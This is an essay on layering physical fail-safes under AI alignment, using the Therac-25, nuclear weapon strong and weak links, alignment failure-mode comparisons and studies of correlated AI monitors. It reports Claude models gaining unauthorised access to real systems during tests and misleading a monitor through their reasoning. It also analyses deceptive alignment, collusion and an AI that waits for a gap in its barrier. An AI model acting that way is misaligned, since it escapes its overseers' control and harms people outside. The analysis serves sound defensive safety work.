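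Biologists had much better evidence for biological containment than developers have about an AI's motivations. They could put 100 million cells on a plate without a chemical the cells needed and count the survivors the next day. They knew which genes they had disabled, and bacteria do not behave differently when someone is testing them. A developer who loosens physical limits because a model has good test scores is making a similar exchange on far weaker evidence.

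Crippling a bacterium is also a limit on capability rather than motivation. The nearest equivalent in AI might be to encrypt a model's weights and keep the key in special hardware that never releases it. A stolen copy of the weights would then be useless on other hardware, whatever the model's goals. Encryption would not prevent harm the model did while running on the approved hardware.

### The Therac-25

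The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread out a fairly weak beam. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a metal target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The great danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in its path.

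An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. It could run without its computer, which its makers had added for convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL relied much more on software and decided not to duplicate all of the earlier model's hardware protection.

In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while other settings stayed on X-ray. The patient was due to receive a radiation dose of 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across.

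The radiation detectors made things worse. The beam was so intense that it overloaded them, and the console showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to continue. The detectors worked well enough in normal treatment but read low in an emergency, when accuracy mattered most.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero. The set-up routine added one to the counter each time it ran, but the counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

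The Therac-20 contained the same fault that caused the Tyler accidents. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students used the machine, then sometimes not again for months. The students made unusual corrections at the console, some of which set off the fault. Because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, the fault that killed people at Tyler was only a nuisance on the Therac-20.

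The older interlocks had protected patients and hidden the problem. Years without injuries on the Therac-20 showed only that the software was safe with the interlocks, but AECL reused parts of it in a machine without them. Similarly, an AI's good record behind physical limits shows only that the AI is safe with those limits. Before removing a limit, developers need to know how often it acted and what would have happened if it hadn't. The Therac-20's blown fuses contained that information, but nobody traced them to the software until after the deaths.

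AECL's own risk estimates were no help. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch system and claimed its analysis showed that the machine was now safer by at least "five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Staff at Yakima later cited that claim to explain why they had not believed an earlier patient had received an overdose.

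A consultant and a Canadian regulator had both recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. AECL agreed to add one only after the sixth accident. It also added a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software was doing. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that he could not be sure all the dangerous software faults had been found, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe.

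That is a strong argument for keeping a simple physical layer under a complex one. The physical layer worked so well here because the harm depended on one measurable quantity, the radiation in a pulse, and turning off the beam stopped it. A force limit on a robot has the same advantages, but few limits on a general-purpose AI do. Developers can also lose the benefit while appearing to keep it, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson observed three decades later in *The Therac-25*.

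### Strong links and weak links in nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon has to work when a president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. Early American designs met the second requirement by keeping the nuclear material in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted shortly before use. As the Cold War intensified, the armed forces wanted weapons ready for immediate use, so designers sealed the nuclear material inside.

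*The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) counts 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in an attack. A safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

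Designers of nuclear weapons had assumed that an accident would usually disable a weapon, for instance by melting solder and breaking the circuits. Plummer and Greenwood write that these designers were expecting the accident itself to create the safety device. Tests showed that burnt wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could let electricity through to the firing circuits. In 1968 the US government limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's normal lifetime and one in a million in any accident.

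Sandia's answer begins with a barrier around the parts needed for a nuclear explosion, which keeps out electricity and other energy that could set them off. A *strong link* is a rugged mechanical switch in this barrier that lets the firing energy through only after receiving a specific signal pattern, often 24 steps long. If each step has two equally likely values, a random sequence has about a one-in-17-million chance of matching. One wrong step usually locks the switch.

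No barrier can survive every fire, so designers add a *weak link*, a part the weapon cannot explode without and that fails permanently under less severe conditions than the strong link. It may be a capacitor made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler that breaks early in a fire, long before the steel around it. By the time a fire is hot enough to destroy the strong link, the weapon can no longer work.

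Safety in a fire depends on one material melting before another, so no sensor has to detect the fire and nobody has to decide what to do. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls this "assured safety" and says that it should hold in any accident, including ones the designers never considered. But the two links have to experience the same conditions. In first-generation designs, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always close to the strong link, and a local hot spot could have destroyed the strong link first. Designers now try to put them side by side.

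The official probabilities are much less certain than the physics. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, describes two independent subsystems for accidents, each with an asserted failure probability of no more than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. Wolfgang explains that designers used two subsystems because a single one with a one-in-a-million failure rate would be much harder to build and almost impossible to verify.

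However, if 1% of each subsystem's failures had a common cause, the combined figure would be about 11 in a million. The individual figures are also hard to prove. Brewer says that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence in one subsystem's figure, under one set of conditions. He says engineers "assert" the required safety on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

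The accident record can't settle the matter either. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of the 32 caused one. Nearly all of the accidents also happened before weapons had strong links, so they provide little evidence of how well strong links work.

Sandia therefore works hard to make independence plausible. It uses different materials, mechanisms and locations for the two subsystems, and sometimes assigns them to different design teams. Since 1968 a separate department, with its own funding and managers, has looked for weaknesses the subsystems share. Plummer and Greenwood admit that lack of space sometimes prevents full independence. Limited space also made it hard to add strong links to the oldest weapons, which suggests that AI developers should design physical constraints into their hardware from the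 start.

Two of Sandia's ideas could transfer to AI. One is to keep the pattern that opens the strong link out of the weapon, since a fault might otherwise release it. Developers could likewise keep the codes that authorise dangerous actions off any computer the AI can read. The other is to make the system fail before its containment does. For example, a sealed server could hold the key to a model's encrypted weights in memory that loses its contents if anyone opens the case. Some commercial security hardware already erases its keys this way.

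The comparison is weaker for harm done during normal operation. A weapon sits idle for almost its whole life, so designers can block its firing circuit by default. An AI agent has to act all day to be useful, and it may use the same network connection for ordinary work and for an attack. Such an attack would not produce the kind of heat that melts a capacitor and disables a weapon in a fire. Strong links also don't stop a person with the authority to use the weapon from using it unwisely.

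### How AI compares

Some of the conditions that made layering work in these fields are missing from AI, or only partly present.

| Technology | Known hazards | Operating experience | Safe state | Opponent inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mostly, though planners underestimated some | About 20,000 reactor-years | Shut down and cooled | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Largely unknown in 1975 | Little at first, then rapid growth | Culture destroyed | No, though bacteria mutate |
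| Radiotherapy | Well known | Decades, but little without interlocks | Beam off | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Well known | Decades of storage and 32 accidents | Permanently disabled | No |
| Powerful AI | Partly known | A few years, with frequent new models | Depends on the use and on where copies are | Possibly |

The "opponent" column shows the sharpest difference, because a misaligned AI might look for gaps between layers, while floods and fires don't. Developers have partial control over the other conditions.

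Early recombinant DNA research shows that people can begin layering protections before they understand the hazards, if they start cautiously and are willing to postpone some work. This was easier because the researchers had agreed to pause and little commercial activity depended on their results. An equivalent pause in AI would cost far more, because companies have already sold their systems to many customers.

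Operating experience is harder to build when the technology keeps changing. A year of safe use provides less evidence about the next model if its abilities or training are different, just as the Therac-20's record provided little evidence about the Therac-25. Developers can learn faster by studying what the IAEA calls precursors, events that could have become accidents in other circumstances. The Hugging Face breach is one, and so is any occasion when a physical limit stops an AI from doing something harmful. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing could leave many precursors unreported.

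A safe state may also need active protection. Fukushima's reactors had already shut down when they lost their cooling. Studies cited by the IAEA in 1996 found that periods of shutdown contributed about as much to the risk of core damage as normal operation. Operators had paid less attention to reactors that were not running. An AI system that is off for repairs deserves similar care, because technicians may have disconnected its alarms or bypassed its switches, and someone could restart it before they finish.

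These conditions vary more between uses of AI than the single row in the table suggests. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has familiar hazards and a simple safe state, and engineers have decades of experience with similar machines. A force limit can protect people from it much as the added circuit protected the Therac-25's patients. A general-purpose agent with internet access has few of these advantages, so a power switch designed on the same principles would deserve much less confidence.

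## What could make both layers fail at the same time?

A single cause could defeat both of an AI's protective layers, just as one flood disabled most of Fukushima's generators. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven alignment techniques, which are ways of giving an AI acceptable goals, to see whether they would fail under the same conditions. They knew of no earlier study devoted to this question.

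### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does much of the scoring, as in Constitutional AI. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a person or a weaker model supervises a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will learn to outperform its supervisor.

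The other four are less established. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants, and developers train a new AI on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things but have no goals of its own.

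A *failure mode* is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The first on Dung and Mai's list is developers' unwillingness to accept the *safety tax*, the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. The next three are very high or suddenly increasing capability, deceptive alignment early in training, and collusion between AI systems. Another is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Some techniques also fail if an AI's work is about as hard to judge as it is to produce. The last is that alignment training may generalise dangerously, so that a model behaves well in familiar situations but not in new ones.

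In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
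| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap to use, but according to Dung and Mai they "share almost all failure modes". All three are vulnerable to the same five, and they differ only in that RLHF avoids collusion, because people give the feedback. This overlap is unsurprising because all three adjust a pretrained model using somebody's judgement of its answers, so they all depend on that judgement being sound. If it isn't, all three could fail together, so a developer who combines them may gain little redundancy.

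Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. If debate works, it would expose a deceptive model, and representation engineering avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. The only failure mode that clearly affects both is dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique on the list except Scientist AI. But nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose system, or that developers can combine it with current training methods.

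The row for iterated amplification is doubtful. Dung and Mai mark the technique as safe from deceptive alignment and collusion, but they write in the accompanying text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. This discrepancy appears in both the October 2025 preprint and the July 2026 conference version. Their discussion doesn't settle it, because they list iterated amplification among the techniques with the fewest failure modes but also write that early deceptive alignment might defeat everything except debate and Scientist AI. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two. They also mark Scientist AI as unclear on capability, but call it vulnerable in the text.

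None of this affects the finding about the three cheap techniques. A bigger limitation is that every entry in the table is a judgement, not a measurement. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and stress that they considered only a sample of techniques and failure modes. A "yes" could mean a 1% chance of failure or a 90% chance, and two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. The table helps developers decide where to look for shared failures, but they can't use it to calculate how often those failures happen.

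### Which of these would weaken a physical layer?

Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls around the AI, though they consider them promising additions. The judgements in the next table are therefore not theirs, but are just as tentative. The table treats the trigger separately from the switch or limit it activates.

| Failure mode | Switch or limit | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to pay the safety tax | The developer may not install or maintain it | The developer may hire too few people to watch, or discourage costly shutdowns |
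| High or sudden capability | It may be too weak for the new system | People may react too slowly |
| Deceptive alignment | No direct effect | It may act late, because the AI gives little warning |
| Collusion | No direct effect | AI monitors may stay silent |
| Emergent misalignment | No effect | No effect, unless a monitor has had the same faulty training |
| Work hard to judge | No effect | It may miss harm if somebody has to judge the AI's work |
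| Dangerous generalisation | No effect, unless the new situation is also outside the limit's design | It may miss unfamiliar kinds of harm |

Both layers could weaken if developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, or as AI systems become more capable. A developer who won't accept a slower model in exchange for safety is unlikely to accept days of lost business while engineers test the power switches.

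Emergent misalignment need not affect the physical layer. If a company trains a model on careless code and the model starts recommending dangerous actions, a relay will still open as reliably as before, and behaviour that bad may even be easy to notice. Against this failure mode, a physical layer would provide the diversity that combining RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation can't.

Deceptive alignment is more troublesome because, although the switch still works, nobody has a reason to use it while the AI behaves well. By the time the AI does something alarming, people may have given it access to more systems, so it could do more harm in the minutes before they respond.

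A simple switch therefore avoids most of the failure modes of motivation shaping, but a trigger that has to interpret the AI's behaviour shares most of them. Both layers can fail together even if the AI isn't looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, though an AI that deliberately does so creates further problems. Every shared cause of failure adds to C, the probability of a common fault in Littlewood and Rushby's bound.

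### Rising capability

A more capable AI can weaken both layers even if its goals and the hardware stay the same. Motivation shaping gets harder because people can't reliably judge work far beyond their own abilities, so they may reward an answer that only sounds true. Engineers may also have chosen the physical limits for an earlier system. If a later AI could compress a working copy of itself from one terabyte to 100 gigabytes, for example, the copy could leave over a 10-megabit-per-second link in about 22 hours instead of nine days.

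Developers can't count on change being gradual enough for them to notice and adjust. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A sudden jump could therefore make a model both less trustworthy and harder to contain while its test results stayed reassuring.

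Developers can reduce this risk by rechecking every physical limit before they run a more capable model. They can also decide in advance which capabilities will require tighter limits, but it is difficult to agree on when a model has reached that point. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to extensive unpublished data when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

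If well-informed evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, developers should tighten the limits as soon as they can't rule out that it has. Waiting for proof would leave the old limits in place when they are most likely to be inadequate.

### One organisation behind both layers

When one company builds both layers, the same managers can set the budget and deadline for each. If a launch is running late, they may shorten the alignment training and postpone inspecting the fail-safe switches in the same week.

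Suppose that 80% of developers are careful, and each of their layers fails on 1% of demands. The other 20% cut corners, and each of their layers fails on 20% of demands. All developers face the same number of demands, and each developer's two layers fail independently of each other. Averaged over all developers, each layer fails on 4.8% of demands, so the product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.23%. The actual rate is 0.81%, and 99% of the joint failures happen at the developers that cut corners.

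Once motivation shaping has failed at one of these companies, the physical layer has a 17% chance of failing too, compared with an average of 4.8%, because the company is more likely to be a careless one. An industry-wide average would greatly understate the risk at careless companies.

Ordinary commercial decisions can weaken a layer even when nobody is being reckless. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how the company chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One version's early training included exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic chose it. The company now believes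 that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably helped make the model unusually misaligned.

That decision affected only motivation shaping, but physical limits can also make a product less convenient. A network cap slows customers down, and a low force limit stops a robot from lifting heavy boxes. Managers who trade a little safety for usability in training may do the same in the hardware.

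One remedy is to give the people responsible for the physical layer their own budget, and managers who aren't responsible for meeting the launch date, as Sandia did for its weapon safety reviewers. Another is to put different organisations in charge of the two layers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a system for keeping AI agents within the law, recommends separating safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations because correlated failures reduce the benefit of having several. For instance, a data-centre owner or a regulator could control the power switch, while the AI's developer remained responsible for its training.

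Outside review is easier to arrange, but its value depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but they are unlikely to discover a fact that the company has overlooked.

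METR later received far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence, though other experts can't fully check the basis for them.

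Secrecy should be less of an obstacle to testing the physical layer. Testing whether a switch cuts the power reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models, so outsiders could watch the test and publish the result.

### AI inside the safeguard

A physical layer loses some of its independence if an AI writes the controller's code or decides when to raise the alarm, because that AI may have the same weaknesses as the AI the layer is supposed to stop.

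Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice tests. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar the mistakes were within each group, comparing only models from different developers. They also corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

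Models also tended to grade similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of the nine rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another family as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

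These results come from older models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from supervising an agent. They also don't establish what causes the similarity. But the trend is worrying, because developers are more likely to rely on AI monitors as AI systems become too capable for people to check.

Buying the monitor from another company may not do much to prevent both layers from failing together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether 15 models from five families could tell true claims from false ones. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share was slightly higher for models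 from different families.

How often two monitors fail together depends on each one's error rate as well as on how closely their errors are correlated. If two monitors each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept about 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving each monitor's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2%. So a developer shouldn't choose a much less accurate monitor just because it comes from another company. A large panel of AI judges isn't a reliable solution either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

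Adding a different kind of mechanism can help much more than adding a different model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One used 174 fixed rules to detect dangerous patterns in the text of each action, and the others were AI judges. The test covered 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that a safeguard should block them.

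| Pair of safeguards | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges that each miss 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| An AI judge that misses 10.5% and fixed rules that miss 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These figures give an estimate of r, the chance that the second layer fails once the first has. When one of the two AI judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time, nearly five times its usual rate. When the AI judge paired with rules missed one, the rules missed it about 12% of the time, close to their usual rate. Under a stricter scoring method, Yang found that two AI judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

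Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the combination. An extra package of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it stopped nothing that had got past any group of three judges, so it didn't make those groups any safer.

Fixed rules have serious limits too. In an unfamiliar field, they missed about 53% of the dangerous actions, and the pairs that included rules were no longer close to independent. Nobody in the experiment tried to evade the safeguards, and Yang warns that someone who knew the rules could word a dangerous action to get past them all. The safeguards were also all software. Still, the comparison supports the basic argument for pairing a trained model with something very unlike it.

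AI-written code has a similar problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. If AI writes both the software that runs an agent and the software meant to shut it down, the same misunderstanding could easily end up in both.

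Engineers can avoid much of this by keeping AI-written code out of the path between the alarm and the switch. If that path needs software, it should be short enough for people to read in full and, ideally, prove correct. An AI monitor can still provide an extra alarm, as long as it can request a shutdown but can't cancel or delay one requested by someone else. Its mistakes will then cause some unnecessary shutdowns but won't block a necessary one.

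### Learning about the AI from the AI

Operators may have to use AI to find out what their AI systems have been doing. When Anthropic searched its records for signs that models had reached the internet during tests, it started with about 481 million transcripts. A first scan reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one transcript every minute, without sleeping, would need more than 17 years to get through those 9.2 million.

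An AI's account of its behaviour may be wrong for the same reason as the behaviour itself. An AI that has persuaded itself to take a harmful action will probably describe that action as acceptable, and operators won't press the button if they believe the AI.

Even careful investigators can rely too heavily on what a model says it believed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported that the models seemed to have believed the targets were simulated. After studying the records more closely, the company wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on Claude's stated beliefs. The models had tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

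An AI monitor can be misled in the same way. Anthropic gave one of its monitors the record of the most serious incident, including the model's written reasoning. That reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Sometimes the monitor does better when it can see the reasoning, though. In another of the incidents, the model eventually noticed that it was causing real harm and wrote this in its reasoning. The monitor would probably have missed that incident without those comments, since it flagged none of the actions on their own. It would be sensible to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would have caught both incidents, but it would also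 cause more false alarms.

Both runs still depend on an AI's judgement, so operators also need data from neither model, such as readings from a meter on the network cable. If the AI reports that it made no outside connections but the meter shows 40 gigabytes leaving overnight, the discrepancy is reason enough to disconnect the AI while people investigate.

### One false assumption in both layers

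Designers can build two very different layers that both rely on the same mistaken belief. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. To varying degrees, the models disregarded or misread signs that the systems they reached were real.

The belief that the tests were isolated had weakened both layers. The testers relied on isolation to contain the models, which ran without some of the safeguards in released versions, as is standard in such tests. The models justified actions that would be harmful in the real world on the grounds that they were in a simulation. So the barrier was missing when the models were most willing to do something that required one. When Anthropic later recreated the most serious case in a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a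 third of the runs, and only after concluding that the setting was fake. Since it was fake, it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

The barrier that failed consisted of software and network settings, so the incidents are evidence about shared assumptions but don't test a physical fail-safe. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so one working barrier would probably have been enough. But the mistake about isolation can't explain all of the misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

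Physical limits can rest on false assumptions just as easily. A company that expects its robot to work only among adults may train it on warehouse scenes and set its force limit for an adult's hand. If a customer uses the robot in a nursery, it may misjudge a toddler's movements and press harder than the child's hand can bear, even if the software and the force limiter both work as designed.

To find such assumptions, the designers of each layer can list everything that must be true for it to work, then compare lists. Any assumption on both lists deserves a direct test or a change to one of the layers. For example, if both layers depend on a network connection being closed, an engineer can unplug the cable and check that nothing gets through. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a test or training run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, which also helps, although the monitors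 are software.

Developers can also make the motivation layer less dependent on the assumption. Much of Anthropic's training happens in simulations, and the company suspects this may incline its models to conclude they are in one whenever they are unsure. Training could instead reward a model for stopping to ask when it can't tell whether a target is real, and for respecting the same boundaries in a suspected simulation as anywhere else.

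Someone who designed neither layer should also review the lists, because people rarely write down an assumption that everyone around them shares. People who have spent two years building a robot for warehouses, for example, may not have thought of the nursery.

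## Does redundancy hold against a system that can plan?

A robot sent to the wrong building can get past both of its protective layers by accident, but a misaligned AI that can plan might do so deliberately, by behaving well until it finds a weakness in the barrier around it. Ordinary reliability figures assume that demands arrive by chance, so they don't cover an AI that chooses them. In Littlewood and Rushby's theorem, for example, pA is the chance that the complex layer fails on a "randomly selected demand".

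### Demands that somebody chooses

In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) writes that engineers who want a reliable program have to cope with "Murphy's computer", which makes random errors. Security engineers instead have to cope with "Satan's computer", which goes wrong in the most damaging way at the worst possible moment.

Risk analysts often estimate risk by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that the chance of success depends on how long the attacker will wait. Suppose a barrier is out of order on one day in a hundred. An AI that acts on a random day gets past it 1% of the time. An AI that can tell when the barrier is out of order, and acts only then, gets past it every time, after waiting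 about a hundred days on average. Hiding the barrier's condition from the AI would remove most of this advantage.

An attacker with better information can also make a defence plan wrong, even when the defender's estimates are reasonable. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, so a defender using an ordinary analysis would expect plan B and spend the whole budget defending against it. Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then switch to plan A. Defending only against plan B would save an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget between the two plans would save an expected 576,000.

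Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability is still useful against deliberate attacks, though some security specialists disagree. They reason that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, and that defenders still don't know when the next successful attack will come or what form it will take. The attacker is also uncertain, because it doesn't fully know the system. Developers who may be facing a planner therefore still need probabilities, but pA is no longer the right one.

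### Where the two-channel proof breaks

The theorem's limit is pA × pB, where pB is the chance that the simple layer, B, has a design flaw. The limit holds only if such a flaw doesn't make the complex layer, A, more likely to fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, because a flaw in the backup wiring doesn't affect the main software. But if an AI tries something harmful only after finding a flaw in the barrier, the flaw causes A to fail.

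Suppose there is a 1% chance that the barrier is flawed, and that the AI attempts serious harm on one demand in a thousand, averaged over all the barriers engineers might have built. The theorem gives a joint failure rate of at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. But if the AI acts only when it has found a flaw, all its attempts fall within the 1% of cases where the barrier is flawed, so it makes an attempt on 10% of demands in those cases. If every attempt succeeds, the true rate is one in a thousand, a hundred times the supposed limit.

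Developers probably wouldn't observe even that one in a thousand, because the AI behaves perfectly unless it has found a flaw in the barrier. Judging by its test record, pA would seem close to zero. Multiplying it by pB would make the estimated risk smaller still, but the actual risk could be as high as 1%.

### What survives

The risk can't go above 1% in this example, whatever the AI does. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, and that combination can't be more likely than B being imperfect. Therefore

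chance that the system fails ≤ pB

This limit, pB, is higher than pA × pB, but it covers the barrier's whole life, because a perfect barrier never fails, while the product covers only a single demand. Over 10,000 demands, an AI that misbehaved at random once in a thousand demands would make about ten attempts. On Littlewood and Rushby's cautious assumption that a flawed barrier would stop none of them, the lifetime risk is about 1% whether the AI plans or misbehaves at random. In practice, a flawed barrier might stop nine random attempts in ten. A planner that understood the flaw would make only the attempt that works, so the cautious assumption is realistic for a planner.

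The limit is only as reliable as the evidence for perfection. Littlewood and Rushby call mechanically checked proofs "uniformly credible" across all cases. If engineers have proved that a circuit opens for every possible input, it doesn't matter who chooses the input. A test record is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the inputs that testers chose.

Triggers rarely meet this standard. If a trigger misses 30% of harmful acts and the AI knows which ones, it could miss nearly all the harmful acts the AI attempts. Always-on limits avoid this problem. Developers still have to add the chance that both layers share a fault.

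A planner also changes the meaning of r, the chance that the second layer fails once the first has. If the AI acts only when it is sure to succeed, r is 100% no matter how good the barrier is. But a better barrier makes the AI less likely to find an opportunity, so the total chance of harm measures the barrier better than r does.

Motivation shaping can still reduce that total. Let d be the chance that training has produced an AI that would exploit a flaw if it found one. Training usually determines this before any particular demand arises, just as a circuit's design determines whether it is perfect. If bad training and a flawed barrier have no common cause, the chance of having both is d × pB, which is 0.05% when d is 5% and pB is 1%.

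Nobody can measure d by ordinary testing, because an AI of this kind might behave well in every test. Developers could defend the 1% figure to a regulator if they had good evidence about the barrier, but they could only hope for the further twentyfold reduction.

### Adding more layers

If the simple layer isn't good enough, developers may want to add several imperfect ones. Four independent layers that each stop 90% of random attempts would let through one attempt in 10,000. But against a planner, that figure is mainly a measure of how long a blind search for a gap would take. An AI that can study the layers or keep trying unnoticed may eventually get through.

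The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker can get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, so it may be better to build one highly secure layer. Extra layers also make the whole system harder to analyse and can interfere with one another.

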